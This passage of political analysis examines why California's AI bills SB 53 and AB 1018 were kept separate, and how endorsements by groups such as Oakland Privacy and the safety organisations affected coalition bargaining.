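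Combining SB 53 with AB 1018 would also have lost SB 53 some supporters. The University of California could hardly have supported a bill that gave it a computing cluster but also imposed AB 1018's testing and appeals requirements on its hospitals. Because the bills were separate, Wiener could keep the university's support for SB 53 while Bauer-Kahan dealt with its opposition to AB 1018.

Endorsing each other's bills would have been easier than merging them, but even an endorsement can mean giving something up. In 2024, Oakland Privacy would not support SB 1047 without amendments, including the addition of a private right of action. It supported SB 53 outright, although that bill had no such right either, and remained a listed supporter after legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections it cared about. Its endorsement may have helped the bill, but giving it unconditionally left Oakland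 Privacy with less to bargain with.

The safety groups faced a different problem, because supporting AB 1018 would have put them in conflict with hospitals, banks, county governments and the courts, which had mostly stayed out of the fights over frontier bills. Avoiding those conflicts was sensible for a small staff trying to get one bill past a reluctant governor, but it meant that the unions and TechEquity, which had helped pass SB 53, got no help from the safety groups on AB 1018.
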